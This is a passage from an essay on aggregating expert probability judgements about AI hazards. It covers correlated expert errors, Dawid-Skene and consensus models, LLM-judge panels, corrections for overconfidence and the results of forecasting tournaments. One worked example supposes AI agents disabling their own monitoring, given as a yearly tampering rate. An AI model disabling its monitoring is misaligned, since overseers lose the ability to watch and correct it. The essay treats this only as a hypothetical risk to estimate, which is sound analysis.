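Their example is a pump failing at a water pumping station during a flash flood. The ten probabilities are synthetic, based on an elicitation for a British project on climate resilience. Eight experts with similar reasons gave probabilities from 0.33 to 0.49, and two with different reasons gave 0.09 and 0.11. The plain average is 0.35. With assumed sample sizes of about 10 both within and between groups, the model gave 0.30.

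The result is lower because the eight similar reports no longer count as eight separate pieces of evidence. Wilson and colleagues attribute the change to the higher correlation within groups, which makes the two groups' weights more equal. Weighting the groups equally would give 0.26.

The grouping is also a judgement. If the organisers decided that four of the eight experts had used one line of reasoning and four another, and gave all three groups equal weight, the figure would be 0.31. If they saw no real difference between any of the ten, it would go back to about 0.35. For an AI hazard, one analyst might put everyone who expects rapid progress in one group, while another might separate those who worry about misuse from those who worry about loss of control. The grouping rule therefore belongs among the assumptions the decision maker writes down before the panel answers.

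The assumed sample sizes also matter. Wilson and colleagues varied them from an average of about 1 to about 100 and tried prior means for the pump's failure from 0.05 to 0.5. The result stayed close to the decision maker's prior mean when the sample sizes were small, but hardly depended on it when they were large.

This happens because a small between-group sample size implies that groups scatter widely around the common probability. If that probability were 30%, a sample size of 1 would put a typical group 32 points away from it, so reports of 41% and 10% from two groups would reveal little about it. With a sample size of 100, a typical group would be less than 5 points away, and the same reports would be strong evidence. But a 31-point gap between the groups would then be very surprising, so the reports contradict the assumption that would keep the result from depending on the prior.

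The pump settings would also be wrong for a rare hazard. If a group's probability were 0.3%, which was the outbreak panel's median answer, a sample size of 10 would imply that half of the group's experts give a probability below one in 100 billion. A sample size of 100 is more believable, since it would put the middle half of the experts between about 0.007% and 0.34%. As with m1 and m0, the decision maker can catch this error by checking which reports the model treats as normal.

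### What the population of experts thinks

For continuous quantities, Wilson and colleagues apply the same structure to each expert's median and to the distances from the median to her low and high values. They tried this on 11 experts who had assessed erosion inside embankment dams, grouped as consultants, working engineers and academics. The experts had answered 11 calibration questions, which the researchers used to check the results and not to set any weights. (They also ran the model, without groups, on 45 panels from the TU Delft collection.)

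Every dam expert was overconfident to some degree, and most gave ranges that usually missed the true value. The model's ranges were much wider, and all 11 true values fell well inside them. On the average log score, which is higher when a distribution gives the true value a higher density, the model scored −0.68, equal weights −1.70 and the best single expert −2.78.

A panel's own answers can reveal overconfidence. If two experts give 90% ranges that don't overlap, at least one range misses the true value, and when this keeps happening, the ranges are too narrow. The dam questions tested the ability to detect overconfidence more than the ability to detect shared bias, because the true values fell on both sides of the model's medians with no clear lean either way.

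Wilson and colleagues interpret the result as an estimate of an underlying distribution that represents the population of experts. They say this interpretation holds when there are many experts, and that the decision maker's prior has more influence when there are few. They also quote Albert and colleagues, who describe their own central parameter "more realistically as the parameter representing the agreement of experts".

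A regulator may find that useful, because it shows what experts of this kind would say if we could ask all of them and stop the largest camp from dominating. The regulator still has to judge how far that answer is from the truth. The Delphi process makes this harder, because experts who read each other's reasons tend to move closer together. They may disagree less because they have corrected each other's errors, or because they have all adopted the same error.

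### Marking a test without the answers

Another family of methods estimates experts' reliability from how they agree with each other across many questions. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates. Suppose a panel classifies many AI systems as dangerous or safe. As in the alarm example, each expert has two rates, but here both are unknown, and so is the true classification of every system.

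The algorithm starts with a provisional answer key, often the majority's verdicts. It calculates how often each expert flagged the systems that the key marks as dangerous and how often they flagged those it marks as safe. It then uses these rates in Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that each system is dangerous. Those probabilities become the new key, and the algorithm repeats the two steps until the probabilities stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out both steps and recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and probably have different biases.

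The method can work well if the experts' errors are independent given the truth. For instance, it gives no weight to an expert who calls everything hazardous, and it does this without using the correct answers. When errors aren't independent, it can give too much weight to unreliable experts.

Suppose 20 of 100 systems are dangerous. Four experts rely on the same benchmark, which detects only 5 of the dangerous systems, so all four call those 5 dangerous and the other 95 safe. A fifth expert runs her own tests and classifies all 100 correctly. The algorithm uses the majority's verdicts as its first answer key and never revises them.

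| | True rate of alarms, dangerous systems | Estimated | True rate of alarms, safe systems | Estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The fifth expert | 100% | 100% | 0% | 16% |

The algorithm estimates that the four experts make no errors and that the fifth raises false alarms about 15 of 95 safe systems. If she alone warns about another system, the algorithm assigns zero probability to danger. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the wrong answer key fits the observed pattern of verdicts exactly. This is the same problem as with θ and b, except that the experts give yes-or-no answers instead of numbers.

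Adding a second accurate and independent tester would make the panel's verdicts about 2,000 times as likely under the correct key as under the majority's key, because the two testers would agree on 15 alarms that would be coincidences if the majority's key were right. But an algorithm that starts from the majority's verdicts would still stop at the wrong key. If a fifth expert began to rely on the flawed benchmark, the wrong key would again fit the verdicts better, by a factor of about 35.

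Swapping "dangerous" and "safe" throughout the answer key, and adjusting every expert's rates to match, fits the verdicts equally well, so a panel that is right 80% of the time looks the same as one that is wrong 80% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models, chooses between the two answer keys by agreement with the majority. That choice is usually sensible, but it assumes that the majority is right more often than not.

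### When consensus is the truth

Anthropologists developed a similar method called cultural consensus theory. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to determining the answer key to a test while simultaneously grading the people who took it. In the simplest version, for true-or-false questions, each respondent either knows the answer or guesses. The probability of knowing it is her competence, D. If guesses are right half the time and respondents are otherwise independent, two people agree on a fraction m of the questions such that

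2m − 1 = D_1 × D_2

With three or more people, the pattern of agreement determines everyone's competence. In the benchmark example, the four experts agree with each other on every system, and each agrees with the fifth on 85 of the 100. The equations give the four a competence of 1 and the fifth a competence of 0.7, but the four actually have a competence of 0.7 and the fifth has a competence of 1.

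*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that cultural consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct and can't be applied to a single question. The assumption suits the theory's original purpose. If an anthropologist wants to know which illnesses a community regards as contagious, the community's consensus is correct by definition, and someone who disagrees with it knows the culture less well. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses the theory in this way to study how language models align with cultures. But whether an AI system is dangerous doesn't depend on what experts believe, so their consensus could be wrong.

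Later versions allow for several consensus truths. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) extends one of these versions to study public opinion. On an expert panel, such a model could find two groups with different answer keys and grade each expert against her own group's key. It couldn't determine which group was right about the hazard.

Peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's, deals with dishonesty rather than error. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models without access to correct answers. Answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone involved has the same prior, which the paper calls unrealistic, or if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. Peer prediction would help with an expert who has a reason to conceal what she thinks, but it would not correct a bias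 that an honest expert shares with the panel.

### Evidence from panels of AI judges

Researchers now often use several language models to judge other models' outputs, and combine their verdicts. These panels are a good test of the methods because the judges answer thousands of questions and humans can check the answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time and the Dawid-Skene method 70.7%. On a second dataset, Dawid-Skene did slightly better than voting (89.5% against 88.7%), and on two others it made almost no difference.

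All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. In half of these errors, the judges labeled a pair a contradiction when the humans did not, although contradictions made up only a sixth of the correct answers. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A measure of disagreement can't flag those cases because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out, the entropy of the votes is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong.

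Results vary a lot between tasks. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested panels of 11 to 20 small models. The Dawid-Skene method beat majority voting on toxic comments (73.5% against 69.1%) and on summaries (70.5% against 60.0%). On two datasets about which of two AI answers is better or safer, it scored about 55%, close to chance, while majority voting scored 70%. Someone without the correct answers would have had no obvious way to tell which kind of task they had.

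Zhao and colleagues try to separate quality from other things that influence all the judges, such as a liking for long answers. Their model can find several shared factors in the scores, but they then need a rule for identifying which one is quality. By default, they assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation. With this assumption, their two versions had the best accuracy on five of six classification and preference datasets. However, the default rule would pick length if the judges' shared preference for it were stronger than their response to quality. For cases where the assumption may fail, they suggest alternatives, including the use of a small set of human-rated examples.

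Modelling dependence can also correct errors caused purely by double counting. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, the first and third of which usually agree. The prior is 50%, and on one item the second and third judges vote yes while the first votes no. A calculation that assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability of yes, even with the correct error rates for each judge. The correct figure is 3.8%, because this unusual combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no.

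On three real tasks, a model that includes interactions between pairs of judges was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for weighted voting that assumes the judges are independent. The model learned the interactions without correct answers, so unlabelled verdicts contain useful information about dependence between judges. But they provide no grounds for rejecting an answer that every judge gives for the same bad reason.

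More capable judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The average error correlation between frontier models and smaller open models was only 0.07. Adding the weaker models therefore gave the panel more independent evidence, but the larger panel was no more accurate than the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

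Hossain and colleagues also found that a low correlation can be misleading, because if a subgroup of judges develops a weakness of its own, the average correlation across the panel can fall while the majority's verdicts get worse. They recommend checking the panel against a small set of trusted examples, both to estimate each judge's accuracy and to find the mistakes that judges share. In one of their tests, 100 examples with human labels were enough to choose a voting rule, and the choice was plain majority voting on all eight datasets. Nobody can label AI catastrophes the way people label summaries and factual claims, by checking them, so any estimate of the size of the shared bias there has to come from outside the panel.

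## What can the decision maker's judgement and other fields' records supply?

A decision maker who has never seen an expert's forecasts scored still knows where the expert trained, who employs her and which evidence she has seen. An analyst can elicit this knowledge by asking the decision maker what the expert would say in different circumstances. The records of experts in other fields then help check whether the decision maker has allowed for large enough mistakes by the expert.

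### Questions about what an expert would say

Suppose the panel has to estimate the annual risk of some AI-enabled attack. The analyst asks the decision maker what one of the experts would probably say if the true risk were 0.1%. The decision maker thinks she would say 0.3%. That is 1.1 higher in log-odds, so the decision maker expects her bias to be 1.1.

The analyst then asks how surprised they would be to hear her say 10%. If they think there is a 5% chance she would say 10% or more, then 10% lies 1.64 standard deviations above the 0.3% they expect. That distance is 3.6 in log-odds, so her spread is s = 3.6/1.64 = 2.2. If they think the chance is only 1%, the same distance is 2.33 standard deviations and s is 1.6.

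Suppose she does say 10%, and the decision maker's prior is centred on log-odds of −6 (0.25%) with a standard deviation of 2. The normal error model gives a posterior centred on 0.84% if s is 2.2, and on 1.3% if s is 1.6. Few people could say confidently whether the chance of that answer was 5% or 1%, but here the difference changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.6.

The analyst should repeat the first question for a different true risk. If the decision maker thinks the expert would say 5% when the true risk is 5%, the expert's bias disappears at high risks, and a single value of b no longer describes her. Her expected answer rises by only 2.9 in log-odds when the true risk rises by 4.0.

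For a one-off event, the decision maker can imagine that the attack has just happened and that they are looking up the forecast the expert filed a year earlier. The number they expect to find is m1. The same exercise for a year without an attack gives m0.

### One expert after another

With several experts, the decision maker also needs to say how their answers go together. Most earlier research estimated this from historical data. Clemen and Winkler (1993), in *Aggregating point estimates*, developed a framework for encoding the decision maker's subjective knowledge instead, and illustrated it with the health risks of ozone. It builds the joint likelihood from a sequence of conditional judgements. For three experts,

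P(x_1, x_2, x_3 | θ) = P(x_1 | θ) × P(x_2 | x_1, θ) × P(x_3 | x_1, x_2, θ)

The first factor comes from the questions above. For the second, the analyst asks the decision maker, "Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and the first expert has said 1%, so you know her estimate is too high. What do you now expect the second expert to say?"

If neither expert has a known bias and the decision maker still expects the second expert to say 0.1%, the two experts' errors are independent. If the decision maker expects 1%, the second expert is a copy of the first. An answer of 0.3% lies between these. In log-odds, the first expert's answer of 1% was 2.3 above the true value of 0.1%, and the decision maker expects the second expert's answer to be 1.1 above it. If the two experts are equally accurate, the correlation is therefore 1.1/2.3, or about 0.48. Most people will find it easier to predict the second expert's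 answer than to name a correlation.

The questions get harder as the panel grows, since the tenth question requires the decision maker to keep nine earlier answers in mind. If the decision maker has no reason to distinguish between the experts, one question about a typical pair is enough. Otherwise it helps to start with the experts whose work the others rely on, and to ask which of the earlier answers would change what the decision maker expects the next answer to be.

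### Selection and incentives

Consider a biosecurity specialist, a machine learning researcher and an employee of the company that built the system. Each either warns that the system is dangerous or says that it is safe. The decision maker's prior is 10%, and after some thought they settle on these illustrative figures:

| Expert | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Probability of danger after a warning | After a reassurance |
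| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity specialist | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Machine learning researcher | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| Developer's employee | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7.4% |

The specialist's reassurance is much stronger evidence than her warning, and the reverse is true for the employee. In both cases, the answer the decision maker didn't expect changes their belief more.

The figures for the specialist are based on the assumptions that people who worry about epidemics are more likely to enter her field and that its funding grows when the threat looks larger. But she has probably watched many experiments fail, which could make her doubt that a chatbot would get a novice very far. She may also keep quiet about a dangerous method because describing it would spread it.

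Selection is harder to judge for the machine learning researcher. People who expected AI to do great harm may have avoided the field, or they may have joined it to work on safety, so her likely answer depends on where the organisers recruited her. Strict regulation could slow her work, but a belief that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous can bring her field money and attention.

The employee may have seen test results that nobody outside the company has. She may also own shares, be fond of her colleagues and have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the most worried employees may already have resigned. For these reasons, she would be unlikely to give a warning if the system were safe. However, a company can benefit from a reputation for frighteningly capable models, or from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so a warning that management has approved deserves less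 weight than one that could get her fired.

People outside the industry have incentives too. A campaign group needs donors, and an academic who has spent years calling the danger science fiction would be embarrassed to change her mind. A decision maker may notice such motives only in people she disagrees with. To guard against this, she can write down what each expert would gain from giving a higher number and from giving a lower one. She can also imagine someone with the same job and the opposite opinion, and check that the figures in the table would stay the same.

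Selection mostly produces shared bias, because everyone in a profession has come through the same filter. The decision maker can't detect this bias from the panel's own answers, so they have to estimate it using their own judgement about the filter.

### How often experts' ranges miss

The decision maker's answers are also estimates, and people are usually overconfident when they estimate uncertain quantities. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises several reviews of studies in which experts and lay people gave ranges for quantities that researchers could check. It also cites a study of past measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, that counted how often a new value fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one.

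Hartley and French give two more recent cases from the TU Delft collection. In one, four experts on children's health insurance in Arkansas answered ten calibration questions. In the other, 14 experts answered ten for a study of whether chronic wasting disease, an infection of deer, could spread to humans.

| Record | Share that should miss | Share that did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 50% ranges | 50% | 55–75% |
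| Reviews, 98% ranges | 2% | 20–45% |
| Physical constants, 2.3 standard deviations | 2% | 10–40% |
| Health insurance experts, 90% ranges | 10% | 58% |
| Chronic wasting disease experts, 90% ranges | 10% | over 51% |

The reviews cast doubt on the decision maker's claim that there was only a 1% chance of the expert saying 10% or more. A 98% range should leave 1% of true values beyond each end, but 20–45% fell outside such ranges, or 10–22% beyond each end if the misses were evenly divided. If the decision maker raises the 1% to 10%, s increases from 1.6 to 2.8, and the posterior after the expert reports 10% is centred on 0.61% instead of 1.3%.

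### From a miss rate to a wider range

An inflation factor multiplies the distance from an expert's middle value to the ends of her range. A miss rate gives a rough idea of how large the factor should be. If errors are normal and centred on the expert's middle value, a 90% range should extend 1.64 standard deviations each way. When 51% of true values fall outside, the range extends only 0.66 standard deviations. The experts on chronic wasting disease therefore needed ranges about 1.64/0.66 = 2.5 times as wide.

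Hartley and French use Bayes' theorem to estimate each expert's factors. They start with a prior centred near 1, the value for a calibrated expert, and update it on her answers to calibration questions, assuming that the same factors apply to all her answers. Following Clemen and Lichtendahl, they treat the experts' factors as draws from a common distribution, so the estimates for each expert also depend on how the others performed. In the insurance study, the typical factors ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 for the lower end and from 2.0 to 11.4 for the upper end. These experts were overconfident at both ends, but more so at the upper end.

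Widening the ranges can remove an apparent disagreement. One question in that study asked what share of adolescents would attend routine check-ups in 2020. One expert was almost sure that it would be above 30%, while the other three put it at around 20% and were sure it would be below 30%. The first expert's ranges had missed the true answer on 80% of the calibration questions. After the correction, her range overlapped considerably with the others', and the panel's combined 90% range ran from 8% to 42%. Equal weights gave 10% to 36%, and Cooke's Classical model, which ignored her, gave 10% to 26%. Hartley and French didn't offer the comparison as proof that their method was more accurate.

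For AI hazards, the decision maker has to take the factor from other fields' records, and it varies a lot between individuals. The same rough calculation gives a factor of 1.6 for the best insurance expert, who missed on 30% of the questions, and 6.5 for the worst. Nobody knows in advance where in this range an expert on AI falls.

### When overconfidence itself varies

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter built a model around this uncertainty. In Shlyakhter (1994), *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, each error is normal, but its true standard deviation is k times the stated one, and k varies from case to case. He assumed that nobody is underconfident, so k is never below 1, and that values above 1 follow half of a bell curve:

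k = 1 + h × |Z|

Here Z is a standard normal variable and h sets how badly people can misjudge their own accuracy. If h is 0, the errors are normal with the stated standard deviation. As h grows, the tails become much heavier. For h of at least 1 and errors of at least three stated standard deviations, Shlyakhter gives an approximation:

probability of an error larger than x stated standard deviations ≈ exp(−x / (0.7h + 0.6))

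An error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about one in 1.7 million under the normal distribution. This probability rises to 2% with h = 1 and to 16% with h = 3. The t-distribution has heavy tails for the same reason.

To estimate h, Shlyakhter compared old values with newer, much more precise ones. His data included 79 measurements of elementary particles, 185 of the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei and 76 of how neutrons scatter. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations, where a normal distribution would give 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the rate under a normal distribution. A wider normal distribution fitted these data very poorly, but h = 1 fitted them well. He found a similar pattern at a former uranium plant in Ohio, where laboratories had measured the same soil samples twice.

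Projections were worse, with h at about 3 for both United Nations forecasts of national populations and US government forecasts of energy demand. The energy forecasters didn't become better calibrated as the target date approached. Their 1987 forecasts for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than their 1983 ones, but the stated ranges were also narrower, so the forecasts missed by about as many standard deviations.

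Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, turned these results into multipliers for a 95% range of 1.9 for h = 1, 3.0 for h = 2 and 4.1 for h = 3. They applied the 4.1 multiplier to a United Nations forecast of France's 2005 population, which widened the range from 58.0–59.7 million to 55.2–62.1 million.

The decision maker can do the same for an AI hazard. Suppose an expert says that 1% of deployed AI agents will disable their own monitoring in a given year, with a 95% range from 0.3% to 3%. The table shows her range after widening it on the log-odds scale. The last column gives the probability that the rate is above 10%, if the decision maker has no other information.

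| Record behind the correction | Multiplier | Corrected 95% range | Probability of a rate above 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.3% to 3% | 0.001% |
| Physical measurements (h = 1) | 1.9 | 0.1% to 8% | 2% |
| Chronic wasting disease experts (normal errors) | 2.5 | 0.05% to 14% | 5% |
| Population and energy projections (h = 3) | 4.1 | 0.007% to 50% | 10% |

Taken at face value, her answer practically rules out a rate above 10%. Each of the three corrections makes a rate above 10% likely enough that a regulator would have to plan for it. With the largest correction, a regulator can infer little from her range except that the rate is probably below one half.

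A decision maker with a prior will rely on it more after such a correction. In the earlier example of Morris's rule, the expert's report received 80% of the weight. Multiplying her standard deviation by 2.5 cuts this to 39%. The posterior's centre falls from 1.2% to 0.54%, and its standard deviation rises from 0.9 to 1.6.

Heavier tails also prevent one expert from overriding the others. Hammitt and Shlyakhter reanalysed the opinions of 16 climate scientists on how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. One scientist's range ended at 1.0°C, while most of the others' answers were consistent with 1.5 to 4.5°C. If the decision maker multiplies the distributions together and takes that limit literally, every value above 1.0°C gets zero probability. Hammitt and Shlyakhter therefore replaced the outer 10% at each end of every scientist's distribution with a long exponential tail before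 combining them. The decision maker could treat an expert who calls an AI catastrophe impossible the same way, so that her opinion counts as evidence without forcing the combined probability to zero.

### May an analyst change an expert's answer?

Besides the earlier worry about accountability, there is a mathematical objection to these corrections. Hartley and French cite work by Joseph Kadane and Baruch Fischhoff, who found that some forms of recalibration lead to inconsistencies if the experts' own probabilities are coherent.

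Correcting each probability separately can easily produce such an inconsistency. Suppose an expert gives each of three kinds of attack a one-third chance of being the next to occur, and an analyst corrects for overconfidence by halving the log-odds of every probability. Each one-third becomes 41%, and the three now add up to 124%. Widening a range for a quantity avoids this problem because the result is still a single distribution that adds up to 1. Hartley and French say that their own form of correction is explicitly excluded from Kadane and Fischhoff's analysis. They add that real experts are often incoherent anyway, even when stating only a few values.

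Shlyakhter took seriously the complaint that a standard factor ignores the details of a particular study. He advised analysts to finish the ordinary analysis first, then apply the factor as a separate, clearly labelled step that anyone who disagrees can reverse. In many cases he would have preferred the experts to widen their own ranges, because that would keep them accountable and they know best which of their answers are shaky. But the analyst then has to check whether they did, because applying the full factor to ranges that are already widened would correct the same overconfidence twice.

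A supra-Bayesian can also reply that the correction does not change the expert's opinion. She said 0.3% to 3%, and the panel's record should show that. The wider range is what the decision maker believes after hearing her. Hartley and French, who favour correction, accept that it is controversial and sometimes unwise. The supra-Bayesian reply is sound in principle, but it leaves open whether a factor borrowed from records about deer or neutrons is at all informative about AI.

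### Do the records apply to AI hazards?

Shlyakhter acknowledged that the available records are usually only partly relevant and recommended using the one that most resembles the problem. In the table, using population and energy projections instead of physical measurements raises the top of the expert's range from 8% to 50%. An AI hazard depends on what people will build and how others will respond, so an estimate of one looks more like a projection than a measurement.

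But overconfidence isn't universal. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters are well calibrated because they forecast many similar events and quickly learn the results. Experts on AI catastrophes have had neither advantage. But physicians' estimates of their patients' chances of survival were also reasonably well calibrated, even though physicians don't routinely state such probabilities. Hartley and French had never seen a real study in which experts were consistently underconfident. A factor above 1 is therefore a sensible default, but the records don't determine how large it should be.

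Almost all these questions also have ordinary answers, such as a population, a mass or an insurance rate. They show how often people's ranges miss, but not whether events that people call one-in-a-thousand happen ten times as often as that. An expert who says there is a 0.3% chance of an outbreak in 2028 hasn't given a range to widen. The decision maker can treat her figure as an estimate of what an ideal judge would say and choose a larger s, but records of physical constants don't show how much larger it should be.

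The projections that look most relevant also omit the worst surprises. Of the 164 countries in the population data, Shlyakhter and Kammen excluded 31 because the forecasts had missed by ten standard deviations or more, some by up to 300. They attributed these errors to unexpected migration, often by war refugees, and to unreliable or politically distorted censuses. With h = 3, the model would predict misses of that size in about 2.5% of countries, but the excluded countries were 19% of the total. Some of these misses reflect bad census figures rather than bad forecasts, but a war that drives people out of a country is more like an AI catastrophe than a slightly wrong birth rate is, and the model's tails come from data that exclude such cases.

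The records are even less informative about shared bias. Shlyakhter's model assumes that the central estimates are unbiased, and the main version of Hartley and French's model leaves each expert's middle value unchanged. Some professions are biased in a known direction. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that financial analysts significantly overestimated the growth of company earnings, and that industrial hygienists substantially overestimated workers' median exposure to chemicals, although they were reasonably accurate about the average. But a regulator can't infer from either result which way AI experts lean.

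Widening the range can't replace that knowledge. Suppose the true rate of tampering is 0.14%, and the expert said 1% because her whole profession overstates it by two units of log-odds. Her original range of 0.3% to 3% excludes the true rate, and widening it by a factor of 2.5 brings the true rate inside. But the probability that any one agent will tamper, which is the average over the whole distribution, rises from 1.2% to 2.6%, or 19 times the true rate, because widening raises the high values by more than it can lower the low ones. To correct the centre, the regulator would need evidence of which way these experts err, and the nearest available record is their scored forecasts of AI progress.

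## Do scored forecasts of AI progress show whom to believe about AI hazards?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also carried out the outbreak survey by Parry and colleagues, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, and few people changed their minds.

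By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
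| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, a decision maker could multiply the ratios, which would favour the experts' probabilities by 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models probably lifted all four results. If the four together count as only one typical question, the evidence favours the experts' probabilities by about 2.8 to 1.

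Experts don't always forecast their own field better than superforecasters do. On the climate questions, experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. In both AI and climate, experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

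The laboratory trial fits the same pattern: superforecasters predicted that fewer novices would succeed than virologists predicted, and the lower forecasts were more accurate. A general tendency to expect little change could explain why superforecasters did worse on AI benchmarks and better on carbon capture and laboratory work. A score on any of these reveals the tendency, but a decision maker doesn't know from it whether the tendency will make forecasts of a catastrophe more accurate.

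### How late the forecasts were

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025). Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties.

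The institute now surveys a larger group every month, a panel of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About half the variance in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's stated uncertainty. Someone who heard only one expert would miss the half that came from disagreement, and would need to make that expert's range about 1.4 times as wide just to account for it.

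In 2025 the median expert on this panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. If it happens, the outcome will favour a forecast of 81% over one of 30% by 2.7 to 1, and if it doesn't, the outcome will favour the 30% forecast by 3.7 to 1.

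A question about whether AI will reach a milestone by a deadline can be settled early only if the answer is yes. Forecasters who expect slow progress can therefore score poorly on it before the deadline, while those who expect fast progress can't. This makes forecasters who expect slow progress look worse in early results than they might on the full set of questions. A decision maker can avoid this bias by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the outcome.

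One such deadline is the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about METR's time horizon. Here, that means the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, so the year's best figure will be at least that high.

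By then the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, whereas the experts said 2030. Correcting both groups for their 2022 errors would apply the larger correction to the superforecasters, who already expected faster progress. Forecasters learn from their mistakes, so a bias estimated from old questions needs its own standard deviation.

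### Did the accurate forecasters see less danger?

The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

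The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with the probabilities they had given to long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. If accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, weighting participants by accuracy barely changes the panel's average risk estimate. The scores therefore give a decision maker almost no help in choosing between 6% and 1%.

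Skill and risk estimates could still be related. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.15 could show up as zero. Scores on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck. If a third of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the correlation between risk estimates and skill itself could be as high as about 0.26.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The institute's original report had likewise found surprisingly high agreement between the most and least concerned participants on 45 shorter-run indicators, and an outcome cannot favour either group when both gave the same forecast.

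Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. If so, how well people reason about questions that will soon be answered is a poor guide to how well they reason about questions that won't be. The camps may also differ in general outlook, since participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

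The laboratory trial provides a second test. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had best predicted its results. Their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, and ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so the difference may reflect the number of superforecasters in the group more than how well its members understood the trial.

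The tournament also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This accuracy score is a useful sign of who listens carefully, but like any score against a consensus, it can't reveal a shared bias.

### From a capability to an outbreak

A scored forecast of AI progress is evidence about one step on the way to harm. For an outbreak caused by a novice with AI help, the steps might be

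annual risk = r + C × L × A

Here C is the probability that AI can give expert laboratory advice by the year in question, and L is the share of novices who could then do the laboratory work. A is the annual probability of an outbreak by this route if every novice could do the work. The background risk r covers everything else, such as accidents in professional laboratories.

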